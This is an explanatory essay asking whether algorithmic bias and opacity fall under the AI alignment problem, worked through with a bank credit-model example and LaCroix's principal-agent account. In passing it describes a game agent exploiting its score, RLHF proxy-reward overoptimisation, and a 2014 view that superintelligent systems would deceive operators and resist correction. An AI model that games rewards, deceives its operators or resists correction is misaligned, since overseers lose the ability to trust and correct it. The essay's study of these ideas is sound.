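# Whether Algorithmic Bias and Opacity Belong Under the Alignment Problem

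## What do alignment, algorithmic bias and opacity mean?

The alignment problem is the problem of making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend, or in keeping with what people value. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure it is the purpose they really want. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase "AI alignment" to researchers who were thinking about highly advanced future systems around 2016. Other academics and companies then took up the phrase, and its meaning broadened.

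Critics of AI systems already in use often make two other complaints. One is algorithmic bias, which means that a system disadvantages particular groups without good reason. The other is opacity, which means that the people who use a system or are subject to its decisions cannot understand how it works. Authors disagree about whether either belongs under the alignment problem. Some call a biased hiring model misaligned, while others keep the word for a narrower kind of failure, often the loss of control over very capable systems.

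### Objective functions and proxies

Most current AI systems come out of machine learning, in which engineers write a procedure that finds rules in data instead of writing the rules themselves. Suppose a bank wants a model to judge loan applications. Its engineers start with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers, called weights. They run the files of past borrowers through it and compare its predictions with what those borrowers did. An objective function turns the comparison into a single number for the computer to minimise or maximise. In a simple case it is the average error over n past files:

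L(w) = (1/n) · Σ error(f(xᵢ, w), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the file of borrower i, yᵢ records whether that borrower repaid, and f(xᵢ, w) is the model's prediction when its weights are w. Training searches for weights that make L small. The computer calculates how a slight change in each weight would change L, shifts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces L, and repeats.

Anything else the bank wanted affects that search only if somebody has put it into L or the data. For this reason, LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, calls objective functions mere proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people really want. He finds proxies at every stage of development. The task engineers set stands in for a real-world problem, the objective function for the true aim, and the training data and benchmarks for the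 world in which the system will run. In predictive policing, for instance, developers want to know where crimes will happen but train their systems on records of past arrests, which LaCroix considers a better measure of police activity than of crime.

A system can do very well on a proxy and badly on the task. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an artificial player of the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Its developers trained it to maximise its score, but it went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Some proxies are better. LaCroix gives AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as a case where people could state the aim precisely and few had competing stakes in it.

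Nobody can write down a formula for the quality of a chatbot's answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives a training objective from people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. First, engineers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model to give higher scores to the kind of answer people preferred. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers score well, typically by maximising the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the language model in training, and π₀ is a fixed earlier version of it. KL measures how much the two versions differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. RLHF is now one part of a longer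 training process, which also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

The penalty for drifting exists because the reward model is also a proxy. Training generates too many answers for people to rate, so the learned score replaces their ratings. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which the proxy score kept improving as the language model moved further from its starting point, while a stronger "gold-standard" reward rose, peaked and then fell. The gold standard was itself a model, so the experiment measured the gap between two estimates of preference, not between an estimate and people's actual preferences. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) cites a similar formal result, that optimising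 a proxy reward can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold.

### Alignment as a relation

Jha and colleagues treat alignment as a relation between two things, x and y, so anyone who calls a system aligned has to say what x is and what it must agree with. In the bank's case, x might be the model's predictions, the decisions loan officers make with them, or the whole lending operation with its staff and software. y might be the bank's instructions, the law against discrimination, or the interests of the applicants. The same model can agree with one of these and conflict with another. Jha and colleagues find that rival definitions of alignment often differ about x as well as y. LaCroix adds that alignment comes in degrees and is always relative to somebody.

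Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, has written the best-known account of what AI could be aligned with. He considers six targets and finds a difficulty with each.

| Target | The system does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what a person tells it to do | It may take them too literally, as when King Midas got his wish that everything he touched should turn to gold |
| Expressed intentions | what the person means | People can intend things that are harmful, irrational or misinformed |
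| Revealed preferences | what the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm themselves or others |
| Informed preferences | what the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to hurt someone |
| Interest or well-being | what is objectively best for the person | Stealing may be in someone's interest, and other people's claims also count |
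| Values | what it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Someone has to decide which values, and who gets to choose them |

The choice among these matters a good deal for bias. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people who have had few opportunities learn to want less. A system that follows their preferences may therefore act on data that reflect entrenched discrimination, and it could treat people unjustly even if it matched their revealed preferences exactly. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values and should not themselves be the target. If that is right, the reward model in RLHF is a proxy for preferences, which are themselves a proxy for values.

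Gabriel mostly considers one person and one machine. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) says much of the field has done the same, partly because even that case is technically hard. The bank's model, however, has one operator and thousands of applicants. For such cases, the paper sets out a richer ideal, social value alignment, which calls for principles that people arrive at together, so that nobody simply imposes their own views.

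Gabriel also splits the alignment problem into a technical question and a normative one. The technical question is how to encode values or principles in a system so that it reliably does what it ought to do. The normative question is which values or principles, if any, people ought to encode. Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can solve the technical part first and load whatever values society settles on later. Reinforcement learning maximises a total reward, which suits moral theories that tell us to maximise some good, such as utilitarianism. It is less clear how to make such a system respect a right that no gain in the total may override. The way engineers build a system may therefore limit which values they can encode in it. Having a system learn from human examples does not avoid the normative question either, because somebody has to choose whose examples it learns from.

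Gabriel offers the point about methods only as a possibility. A case from work on bias shows more concretely how the two questions are connected. Language software often represents words as lists of numbers, which pick up associations from the software's training text. Großmann describes a 2016 method for "debiasing" these numbers that removed the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". The procedure is mathematical, but somebody had to judge which association was a harmful stereotype and which was part of a word's meaning.

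### Algorithmic bias

Algorithmic bias is a systematic pattern in a system's outputs that unjustifiably disadvantages some people or groups. If a bank turns down one good applicant by chance, that is a mistake but not a bias, because it isn't systematic. If the bank turns down people who defaulted on their last five loans, it disadvantages a group, but it has a decent reason. Statistics can show that a pattern exists, but whether the pattern is justified is a moral question and often a legal one.

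Attempts to measure bias in computer systems go back at least to the 1980s. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias by where each arises, and later authors still use their account. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, summarises the scheme in its entry on algorithmic bias. The examples here are simple illustrations.

- **Pre-existing bias** has its roots in social institutions and practices. Loan officers spend years refusing applicants from one district whatever their income, and a model that learns from their decisions goes on refusing them.
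- **Technical bias** arises from technical constraints. A recruiter's screen has room for ten names at a time, the software sorts them alphabetically, and applicants near the end of the alphabet get less attention.
- **Emergent bias** arises in the context of use. A benefits office installs a form that suits its fluent, literate applicants. Ten years later many applicants are new to the language, and the same form turns away people who qualify.

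Only the loan officers' case involves training data. The recruiter's software need not use machine learning, and nobody changed the program in the benefits office. All three cases produce the kind of pattern people complain about as bias, but correcting an objective function would not help in the last two.

### Opacity

Opacity is the condition in which people who need to understand a system's workings or decisions cannot. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, on which a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not then know everything relevant to understanding it. The bank's model may be opaque to an applicant because the bank keeps it secret, to a loan officer because he has no training in statistics, and to the engineers who built it because its weights are too many and too entangled to follow,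 even though they can usually read every one. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) explains the engineers' position by distinguishing the training of a neural network from the network that results. The training procedure is so well understood that beginners write their own versions of it, but the finished network combines so many quantities in such non-linear ways that nobody can read off how it works.

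### What the research fields study

Fairness researchers study how a system's decisions and errors differ between groups. They might compare the rates at which a lending model wrongly refuses women and men. They also propose fairness criteria, which are formal conditions on such differences, and look for ways to meet them. Value Sensitive Design, a related tradition, is a method for building chosen values into a technology from the start. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* dates it to the rapid computerisation of the 1990s.

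Transparency research studies what people need to know about a system, its data and its use, and how they can find it out. The related field of interpretability research investigates what happens inside a model. Alignment research covers how to get a system to meet a chosen target and how to check that it does. LaCroix reports that in practice it now includes interpretability as well as RLHF, robustness and evaluation, so the fields overlap.

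In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) reject the stereotype, often seen in public, of two hostile camps, an "Ethics" camp that cares about present social harms such as bias and an "Alignment" camp that cares about human extinction. They think the communities do differ, above all in how likely each considers an AI that nobody can control, but they also find a good deal of common ground, including support for many of the same policies.

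### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether bias and opacity "are" alignment problems may be arguing about any of three things.

One question is whether bias or opacity counts as an alignment problem under a given definition of alignment. Once the definition specifies what must be aligned with what, we can answer this by examining the case. Suppose the target is the bank's instructions, and the bank told its engineers only to predict repayment. A model that does so is aligned, even if it treats one district unjustly. The same model is misaligned if the target is instead the interests of everyone it affects.

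Another question is whether the definition is useful. Großmann objects to counting every harmful outcome as misalignment, because the word then becomes a catch-all explanation for failure that nobody can test. Bristow and colleagues worry instead that "misalignment" can serve as a euphemism when a biased automated decision has damaged someone's job prospects or criminal record. Neither objection shows that bias falls outside a broad definition, and someone could reject such a definition precisely because it includes bias.

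The third question is who should do the work. Jha and colleagues warn researchers against confusing distinctions of scientific scope with distinctions of policy, and the warning applies here. Calling the bank's model misaligned does not make an alignment laboratory the right group to fix it, since a regulator or the bank's own statisticians may know far more about lending.

Authors can combine these answers in any way. One might think that biased lending counts as an alignment problem under a broad definition, but that the definition is too loose to guide research. The same author might think alignment researchers should help anyway, because their interpretability tools could show which features of an application lead to refusals. Another might find the broad definition illuminating and still want to leave the problem to fairness researchers and the courts.

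## Which definitions of alignment include bias and opacity?

A bank trains a credit model to cut its losses from defaults, and the model rejects reliable applicants from one district. This is algorithmic bias. Whether it is also misalignment depends on the definition and, under several definitions, on the bank's attitude. Four versions of the case show this.

- The bank did not want this. It meant the model to treat equally reliable applicants alike.
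- The bank does not care. It wants low default losses and minds neither the unfairness nor the business it loses.
- The bank wants it. Its managers would rather not lend in the district, and they adopt the model because it keeps the district out.
- The bank cannot tell. It would object if it knew, but nobody there can follow how the model reaches its decisions, and refused applicants never get the chance to show that they would have repaid.

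### Machines smarter than people

*Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives one of the earliest definitions. It calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if the system reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein restrict the word to such systems because they expect a superintelligent system to have reasons, by default, to take resources people are using, deceive its operators and resist correction, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. They think testing would not be enough to rule this out, because such a system might find strategies its programmers had never imagined. Their definition does not cover any of the four versions of the credit model, so under it the model is neither aligned nor misaligned.

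*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) is about keeping increasingly capable learning systems in line with their operators' interests. It is also concerned with future systems, but one of its examples is a very simple classifier. In an old story, which the paper calls a parable, the US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did suspiciously well. All the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, so the network was sorting the pictures by brightness.

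The credit model may have made the same mistake by relying on the district, as the tank classifier relied on the weather. Taylor and colleagues wanted methods by which a system could detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and ask a person. They were interested in the classifier for what it might teach about much more powerful machines, so the resemblance doesn't make biased lending an alignment problem in their sense. But it does mean that people who used "alignment" narrowly were already studying failures of this form.

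### Two definitions from 2018

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explicitly included bias in alignment. They compare an AI system's reward function to a contract. An ideal contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts have gaps. A farmer who promises 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 probably doesn't mean to promise them if a hurricane destroys the crop, even if the contract never mentions hurricanes. Law and custom help fill such gaps in contracts between people. Designers of AI systems also leave gaps, because they cannot foresee every circumstance, more careful engineering costs money, and no known technique can express some of the things they want. The paper therefore treats a misspecified reward as routine and largely unavoidable.

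Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield define a system as misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the "relevant humans", who include the designer, the user and others the system affects. They see this as a general description of problems that go by many names, and they call fairness and bias in machine learning "fundamentally alignment problems". Their example is a hiring system that ought to discriminate between candidates on ability but not on gender or race. They also list accidents that arise because people have a limited capacity to oversee a system, and opacity would fit most naturally there.

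The refused applicants are relevant humans, so the credit model is misaligned in all four versions, even when the bank gets exactly what it wants. Awkwardly, if the bank wants the district kept out and the district wants loans, no model can suit both, so even a perfectly fair one would be misaligned with the managers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that any way of combining people's values requires a collective judgement, and that some misalignment with somebody's values is inevitable.

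In the same year, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a much narrower definition, under which an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He wanted a name for the part of the problem he considered most urgent, and he thought broader definitions included other problems that would need quite different techniques. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, he called alignment in this sense "intent alignment" and gave as the stereotypical bad case a system that wants the world to contain a lot of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

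An intent-aligned system can still make mistakes. In one of Christiano's examples, an assistant buys apples because he believes his employer likes them, but the employer prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned but misinformed. The same distinction between being misinformed and being misaligned matters when the bank did not want the refusals. A model that is trying to treat reliable applicants alike, but wrongly rates people in the district as bad risks, resembles the assistant. A model that pursues low default figures whatever the bank thinks about equal treatment does not, even though it might refuse the same people.

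If the bank is indifferent, or wants the district kept out, a model that is trying to do what the bank wants is intent aligned, and the injustice must be classed as some other kind of problem. The definition also doesn't depend on whether the bank can tell what the model is doing. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, a newsletter post by a researcher on existential risk from AI, treats whether anyone can tell that a system is aligned as a separate "assurance problem". The post also uses "intent alignment" more loosely, for a system that behaves as intended. In that sense, the credit model is not intent aligned if the bank did not want the refusals, even if they resulted from an innocent mistake.

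### Aligned with whom?

Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) plainly counts both bias and opacity as parts of its subject. Its first three chapters, on representation, fairness and transparency, present complaints about systems already in use, and later chapters turn to reinforcement learning and to machines that learn what people want. Christian describes the alignment problem as getting models to capture our norms and values, to understand what we mean and, above all, to do what we want. Korinek and Balwit (2022) object in *Aligned with Whom?* that this leaves open who "we" are. The answer hardly matters if the bank did not want its model to refuse the applicants, because the model has then failed both the bank and the applicants, but if the bank did want the refusals, the answer determines whether the model is misaligned.

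Korinek and Balwit define two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on other people. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The difference between the two is externalities, which are effects on people who have not agreed to them and are not compensated. Their examples of externalities include unfair discrimination against loan applicants.

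Korinek and Balwit describe two versions of a case in which Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. In the first, Mark is dismayed, and they call the case a failure of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a goal. In the second, he learns of the polarisation and changes nothing, and they call it a failure of social alignment, even though the software could be identical in both versions.

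Korinek and Balwit treat bias similarly. In their example, Ted wants a résumé screener without racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data. The system still makes biased decisions because it picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race. This is a failure of direct alignment because Ted was trying to avoid that result. Direct alignment is thus a stricter test than intent alignment. It includes three steps: working out the operator's goals, conveying them to the system and turning them into actions. Korinek and Balwit place this failure in the third step, which they acknowledge some authors would leave out of alignment.

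So the credit model is directly aligned only if the bank approves of the refusals or is indifferent to them. Social alignment is harder to judge. Ideally, society would rank every option the model has, but voting cannot always produce such a ranking. With three voters and three options, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under some modest conditions, only a dictatorial rule avoids such problems.

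Korinek and Balwit settle for a partial ordering, which contains only the rankings people generally agree on. People might agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing how B compares with C. A system violates social alignment when its choice contradicts one of the agreed rankings.

Whether the bank's refusals violate social alignment therefore depends on the district. Korinek and Balwit think that society generally agrees that nobody should actively discriminate against minorities. If most people in the district belong to an ethnic minority, and the model uses the district as a stand-in for ethnicity, the refusals violate social alignment. If the district is a new suburb where few people have ever borrowed, there may be no general agreement on how much effort the bank should make for its residents. Without such agreement, the refusals can't be judged by social alignment, even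 though the applicants are just as reliable.

### Offensive chatbots and the question of capability

Language models gave many more researchers a reason to use the word "alignment". OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could do a wide range of tasks, but users had to coax it into doing them because OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI then used alignment techniques to make such models follow instructions. According to *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, researchers began to use "alignment" to mean little more than getting language models to do what we want, rather than getting them to want to do it.

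The paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback, is a prominent example. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) concluded that large language models were not aligned with their users because the models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful output. Racist abuse is toxic, so by this usage at least some bias is misalignment, provided that the users object to it.

Dung (2023), in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, defends a similar conclusion but keeps the idea of trying, defining the alignment problem as the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. Bad results alone don't show misalignment, because the system may lack the ability to do better. For example, a crude chess program that loses to mediocre opponents is bad at chess rather than misaligned. In early 2023, people could get ChatGPT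 to make racist, antisemitic and homophobic statements by asking it to play a part. To call this misalignment, Dung has to show that it wasn't caused by a lack of ability, and he gives three reasons.

One of his reasons is that inoffensive text seems no harder to write than offensive text. This is his weakest reason, since it relies largely on what people find easy, and machines often struggle with such things. Another is that a slight change to the prompt can improve a model's answers, which suggests that the model already had the ability. That is better evidence, but it also makes the distinction difficult to apply. BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?* says it is often unclear what a language model can do, and so whether a failure is one of competence or of alignment, partly because new prompting techniques seem to unlock better outputs.

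His best reason is that greater capability sometimes makes models behave worse. A large model may pick up a subtle association between certain questions and racist answers that a smaller one would miss. Making the large model more capable would be unlikely to fix this.

Dung also considers the objection that ChatGPT was aligned after all, because it was trying to please human raters, as OpenAI had trained it to do. He replies that the ratings were only a means. The designers wanted helpful, honest and harmless text, but the system's goal was probably some blend of predicting text and earning good ratings.

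Dung's distinction separates two ways a model could produce refusals that the bank did not want. In the first, the applicants' files contain enough information to identify the reliable people in the district, but the training objective penalises only defaults. Refused applicants cannot default, so the model incurs no penalty for turning down the whole district. It is able to do what the bank wanted but aims at something else, so it is misaligned. In the second, loan officers avoided the district for decades, so the bank has almost no repayment records from it. No model could learn from those records which residents are reliable. The model lacks the capability to do what the bank wanted, and on Dung's account it may be perfectly aligned.

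Dung defines alignment by what a model's designers want, so a bank that designs its model to keep the district out has an aligned model by his definition. He treats malicious designers as part of a separate ethical problem, about whose values a system should serve. If the bank buys its model from another company, the model might do just what that company wanted, and so count as aligned, without doing what the bank wants.

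### The three concepts of Jha and colleagues

In 2026, Jha and colleagues sorted definitions of alignment into three groups, which they argue can conflict in practice. One group, Task Reliability, compares a system's measurable behaviour with what its developers intend. A system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones in any respect, whether or not it was trying. Jha and colleagues put InstructGPT in this group. On this definition, the model used by the bank with hardly any records from the district is misaligned, and so is Dung's weak chess program.

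Social Judiciousness concerns systems in the settings where people use them. A system is misaligned if its outputs create, perpetuate or worsen undesirable trends in society. The credit model is misaligned in this sense if it adds to an existing pattern of exclusion, even if its managers are delighted with it. Jha and colleagues distinguish harms that come from biased or unrepresentative training data from harms that powerful or malicious people deliberately cause. The bank that did not want the refusals may need better data, but this would do little for applicants at the bank that wants to exclude them.

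Takeover Avoidance keeps the 2014 usage. Jha and colleagues define a system as misaligned in this sense if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world". They limit the concept to the targets of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, so it doesn't cover a credit model that a bank built to exclude a district, although the quoted words alone might.

The verdicts in the table depend on the assumptions that it makes sense to say the model has a goal and that most people would condemn the refusals.

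| Definition | Bank did not want this | Bank does not care | Bank wants it | Bank cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter-than-human systems (2014), Takeover Avoidance | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
| Welfare of relevant humans (2018) | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Intent alignment (2018) | Misaligned, unless the model made an honest mistake | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned, unless the model made an honest mistake |
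| Christian's "our norms and values" (2020) | Misaligned | Depends who "we" are | Depends who "we" are | Misaligned |
| Direct alignment (2022) | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Social alignment (2022) | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Dung's designers' goals (2023) | Misaligned, unless the model lacked the ability | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned, unless the model lacked the ability |
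| Task Reliability, including InstructGPT | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned | Misaligned |
| Social Judiciousness | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |

The first and last columns are identical because opacity does not change the bank's model, and none of these definitions makes alignment depend on what the bank knows. Opacity only keeps the bank from finding out whether the model is aligned. It can count as a failing in its own right if the standard for alignment rules it out. If the developers wanted a model that could explain its refusals, an opaque one lacks Task Reliability. If the spread of decisions that nobody can explain is itself an undesirable trend, the model falls short on Social Judiciousness. Most of these definitions therefore cover bias more easily than opacity.

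### Can a credit model try to do anything?

Intent alignment and Dung's definition both refer to what a system is trying to do. A credit model may be just a formula that turns an application into a number, and it's odd to say that a formula is trying to do what a bank wants.

Taylor and colleagues use the convention that a system "has goals" if it is optimising some objective function. By this convention, the credit model's training process has a goal, because it reduces default losses, but it's doubtful whether the finished model has one. Once the bank starts to use the model, its weights stay fixed, and it calculates scores without comparing options or searching for anything. Christiano warns against inferring a system's motives only from the objective that shaped it. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproductive success, yet few people organise their lives around it.

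Dung sets a weaker requirement, under which a system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. This works well for a chess program, which is easier to predict if we suppose it wants to capture the queen. For models that learn from labelled examples, as credit models usually do, he says only that the goals may be harder to specify and would depend on the training task. Korinek and Balwit take a similar view of agents and apply it more broadly, counting even image classification as a goal.

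The usefulness test probably gives different answers for different credit models. If the model adds up points for income, savings and past defaults, a loan officer can predict its output from the formula, and describing it as having goals adds nothing. If the bank runs a system that sets credit limits, tracks what customers do and changes its offers to keep losses down, the system's behavior may be much easier to predict by asking what would keep losses down. Christiano grants that alignment becomes hard to talk about when a system's capabilities are very low. For the points formula, the intent alignment row should probably read "does not apply" in every column. That wouldn't excuse the bank, because its managers do have goals.

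### Which disagreements are only about words?

One way to find out is to drop the word "aligned" and see whether any disagreement remains. In the case of the bank that wants to keep the district out, Christiano could say that the model is trying to do what the bank wants, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield could say that it works against the welfare of the people it refuses. Both statements can be true, and Korinek and Balwit in effect assert both under two labels. Likewise, someone who uses the 2014 definition and denies that biased lending is an alignment problem may only mean that credit models are not superintelligent.

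There is a real disagreement about whether the model at the bank that did not want the refusals had the wrong objective or lacked the information to do better. Engineers can investigate this, for example by keeping the training data the same and changing the objective so that it also penalises the refusal of reliable applicants, with reliability judged from the repayment records of past borrowers. If the model then starts to accept reliable people from the district, the data already contained the necessary information. If nothing changes, missing data become a more likely explanation, though an unsuitable kind of model could produce the same result.

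Agreeing on a definition would not answer Gabriel's normative question either. Two people could both adopt Social Judiciousness and still disagree about whether the bank owes anything to applicants whose reliability would be expensive to verify.

Jha and colleagues also see a factual disagreement about the future. Since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they argue, researchers who prefer another conception of alignment must find a takeover implausible. That doesn't follow, because a statistician could take the danger seriously and still work on bias in lending, where the harm is happening now and she knows how to reduce it. But some researchers do think a takeover is likely enough to plan for, while others call the idea nonsense, and they would still disagree if everyone adopted the same definition.

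## How does the principal-agent account make them cases of misalignment?

Under most of the definitions so far, the credit model is aligned if it meets a standard, such as the bank's wishes or the welfare of everyone affected. Travis LaCroix, a philosopher at Durham University, starts instead from the fact that the bank has handed a task to the model. He builds his definition of the alignment problem on economists' work on what goes wrong when one person acts on behalf of another.

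### A car owner and a mechanic

In economics, the person who hands over a task is the principal and the one who carries it out is the agent. LaCroix's *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022) lists everyday pairs: shareholders and a chief executive, voters and their representative, a shopper and the grocer who picks out her order. In another of his examples, a woman's car runs badly and a mechanic tells her several parts need replacing. She wants only the necessary work, but he may want a bigger bill, and she doesn't know enough about cars to argue.

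The customer may lack several kinds of information. Before she hires the mechanic, he knows how good he is at his job and she doesn't. Economists call this hidden information. They call the resulting problem adverse selection, because the terms an uninformed customer offers can attract the wrong people. If she will pay only an average price, careful mechanics with high costs may turn the job down while careless ones accept it.

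Once the owner has left her car, she also can't watch the mechanic work, so he can charge for three hours and work for one. This is called hidden action, or moral hazard. In the usual example, a driver whose insurer pays for every accident may take less care, and the insurer can't see how he drives. Insurers therefore make customers pay part of each loss.

Finally, both may know that he fitted a used part and charged for a new one, but she may be unable to prove it. Economists call this non-verifiability. A contract promising her a new part is then little help, because no court can enforce it.

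### Conflicting aims and missing information

The mechanic's greed does not explain all of this if, as LaCroix argues, conflicting aims are neither sufficient nor necessary for a principal-agent problem in economics.

To see why they aren't sufficient, suppose that the owner and the courts could see everything, including which parts are worn, what the work costs the mechanic and how he spends the afternoon. She could offer a contract that pays him a fair price if he replaces exactly the worn parts and nothing otherwise. He would still like a bigger bill, but he would now do best for himself by doing the job she wants. Economists can prove this within their model, though LaCroix concedes that the model is idealised.

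LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, uses a simple game to show that conflicting aims aren't necessary either. The principal picks a number from one to ten, and both players win a prize if the agent guesses it. If they can't talk, the agent will fail nine times out of ten, even though both want the same thing. LaCroix concludes that missing information, not a conflict of aims, generates principal-agent problems.

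The guessing game is a less standard case than the contract. Economists usually say an incentive problem involves both conflicting interests and private information. When people share an aim and differ only in what they know, economists have tended to speak of coordination within a team. Missing information also doesn't always cause trouble. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a principal can sometimes get around it by, in effect, selling the project to the agent. Suppose a manager knows better than the owner of an orchard what it costs to tend the trees. If the manager rents the orchard for a fixed sum and keeps the whole crop, he has every reason to do whatever work is worth doing. This works only if he can afford the rent and doesn't mind the risk of a bad harvest, but it shows that LaCroix went too far in 2024 when he called informational asymmetries "necessary and sufficient"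 for such problems.

His argument about AI needs only the more modest claim that people can delegate a task to something with the right goal and still get a bad result because they lack information.

### The structural definition

LaCroix (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, a textbook that also argues for his own view, proposes what he calls the structural definition, and he repeats it in his 2026 paper. The alignment problem, on this definition, is a problem that comes from delegating tasks to AI systems. It can arise whenever a human principal gives a task to an artificial agent and at least one of two conditions holds:

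- (a) the agent's objective function does not match what the principal, or principals, really want;
- (b) the principal and the agent have different information.

The word "can" in the definition means that the conditions show where to look for a problem but don't settle whether there is one. A loan officer who doesn't understand the bank's credit model satisfies condition (b) even if the model treats every applicant well. The definition also doesn't include an account of what misalignment is, though condition (a) relies on some notion of it. It therefore leaves open whether opacity alone is ever enough to make a system misaligned.

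Condition (a) departs from economics. The car owner can pay the mechanic to set his own aims aside, which is why full information solves her problem. The credit model has no other interests the bank could appeal to. If its objective function is wrong, it will keep producing wrong decisions until somebody changes the function, however much the bank knows. LaCroix (2026) accepts this difference and says that, with AI, mismatched aims can produce the problem by themselves.

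That qualifies LaCroix's bolder claim from 2022 that alignment problems and principal-agent problems are identical in their formal structure, not merely analogous. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had claimed only an analogy, and they noticed the same difference. An employee arrives with her own interests, whereas a designer gives an AI system its goal, so their goals should match. But they add that a conflict of interest appears once the system runs on a reward function that differs from what people want, because a gain by either measure can then come at the expense of the other.

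### Where bias, opacity, privacy and environmental harm belong

LaCroix describes misalignment along three axes. The objectives axis concerns how well the objective function captures what the principals want. The information axis concerns how well they can observe, understand and check the system. The principals axis concerns which people count and how much their interests conflict.

He uses "principal" very broadly, to cover both shareholders and stakeholders. His "shareholders" need not own shares, and the group includes developers, companies, users and even regulators. Stakeholders are anyone directly or indirectly affected by the system's creation or use. Both the bank and every applicant its credit model refuses are therefore principals of that model.

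On the principal-agent account, the model is misaligned relative to somebody in all four versions of the bank's case, but in different ways. If the bank did not want its model to refuse reliable applicants from the district, the fault is on the objectives axis. If the bank wanted the refusals or didn't care, the model serves the bank but fails the district, which is a conflict on the principals axis. If the bank can't tell what the model is doing, there is also a fault on the information axis.

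| Complaint | Axis | Why LaCroix puts it there |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Objectives | Engineers train systems on proxies, such as past arrests, that fail to capture what people want |
| Opacity | Information | People cannot trace how a system gets from input to output, so they cannot assess what they are relying on |
| Privacy | Principals | Companies benefit from personal data that they often take without consent, and marginalised groups bear much of the cost |
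| Environmental harm | Principals | Mining and carbon emissions mostly hurt poorer people, who had no say in building the systems |

On the information axis, LaCroix looks for a counterpart to each of the mechanic's advantages. For adverse selection, he points to the fact that neural networks are black boxes, so a bank that buys one takes on an agent whose workings it doesn't understand. For moral hazard, he points to systems whose operation or learning nobody can fully observe, such as one that learns by trial and error and may try something dangerous. For non-verifiability, he points to the difficulty of checking the work of ever larger and more complex systems.

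The last of these stretches the economists' term. The car owner and the mechanic both know about the used part but cannot prove it in court, whereas nobody finds out whether an applicant the bank refused would have repaid.

LaCroix believes this scheme covers problems that Gabriel's division into a technical and a normative question leaves out. Gabriel's two questions, how to encode values and which values to encode, both concern the objectives axis. A bank could answer both well and still give applicants no way to see how it judged them or to challenge the result.

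### Predictive policing, step by step

LaCroix's main example, which involves all three axes, is software that some police departments use to decide where to send patrols. He charitably assumes that the departments want to reduce crime by using their officers efficiently. The engineers give the software the narrower task of predicting where crime will happen. Because nobody can observe future crime, they train it on arrest records, which reflect where the police have been looking.

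In a hypothetical example, two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The police department has ten patrols, and each makes ten arrests a month wherever it goes. For historical reasons, six patrols work in North and four in South, so the department records 60 arrests a month in North and 40 in South. From these records, the software estimates that North has 50% more crime than South.

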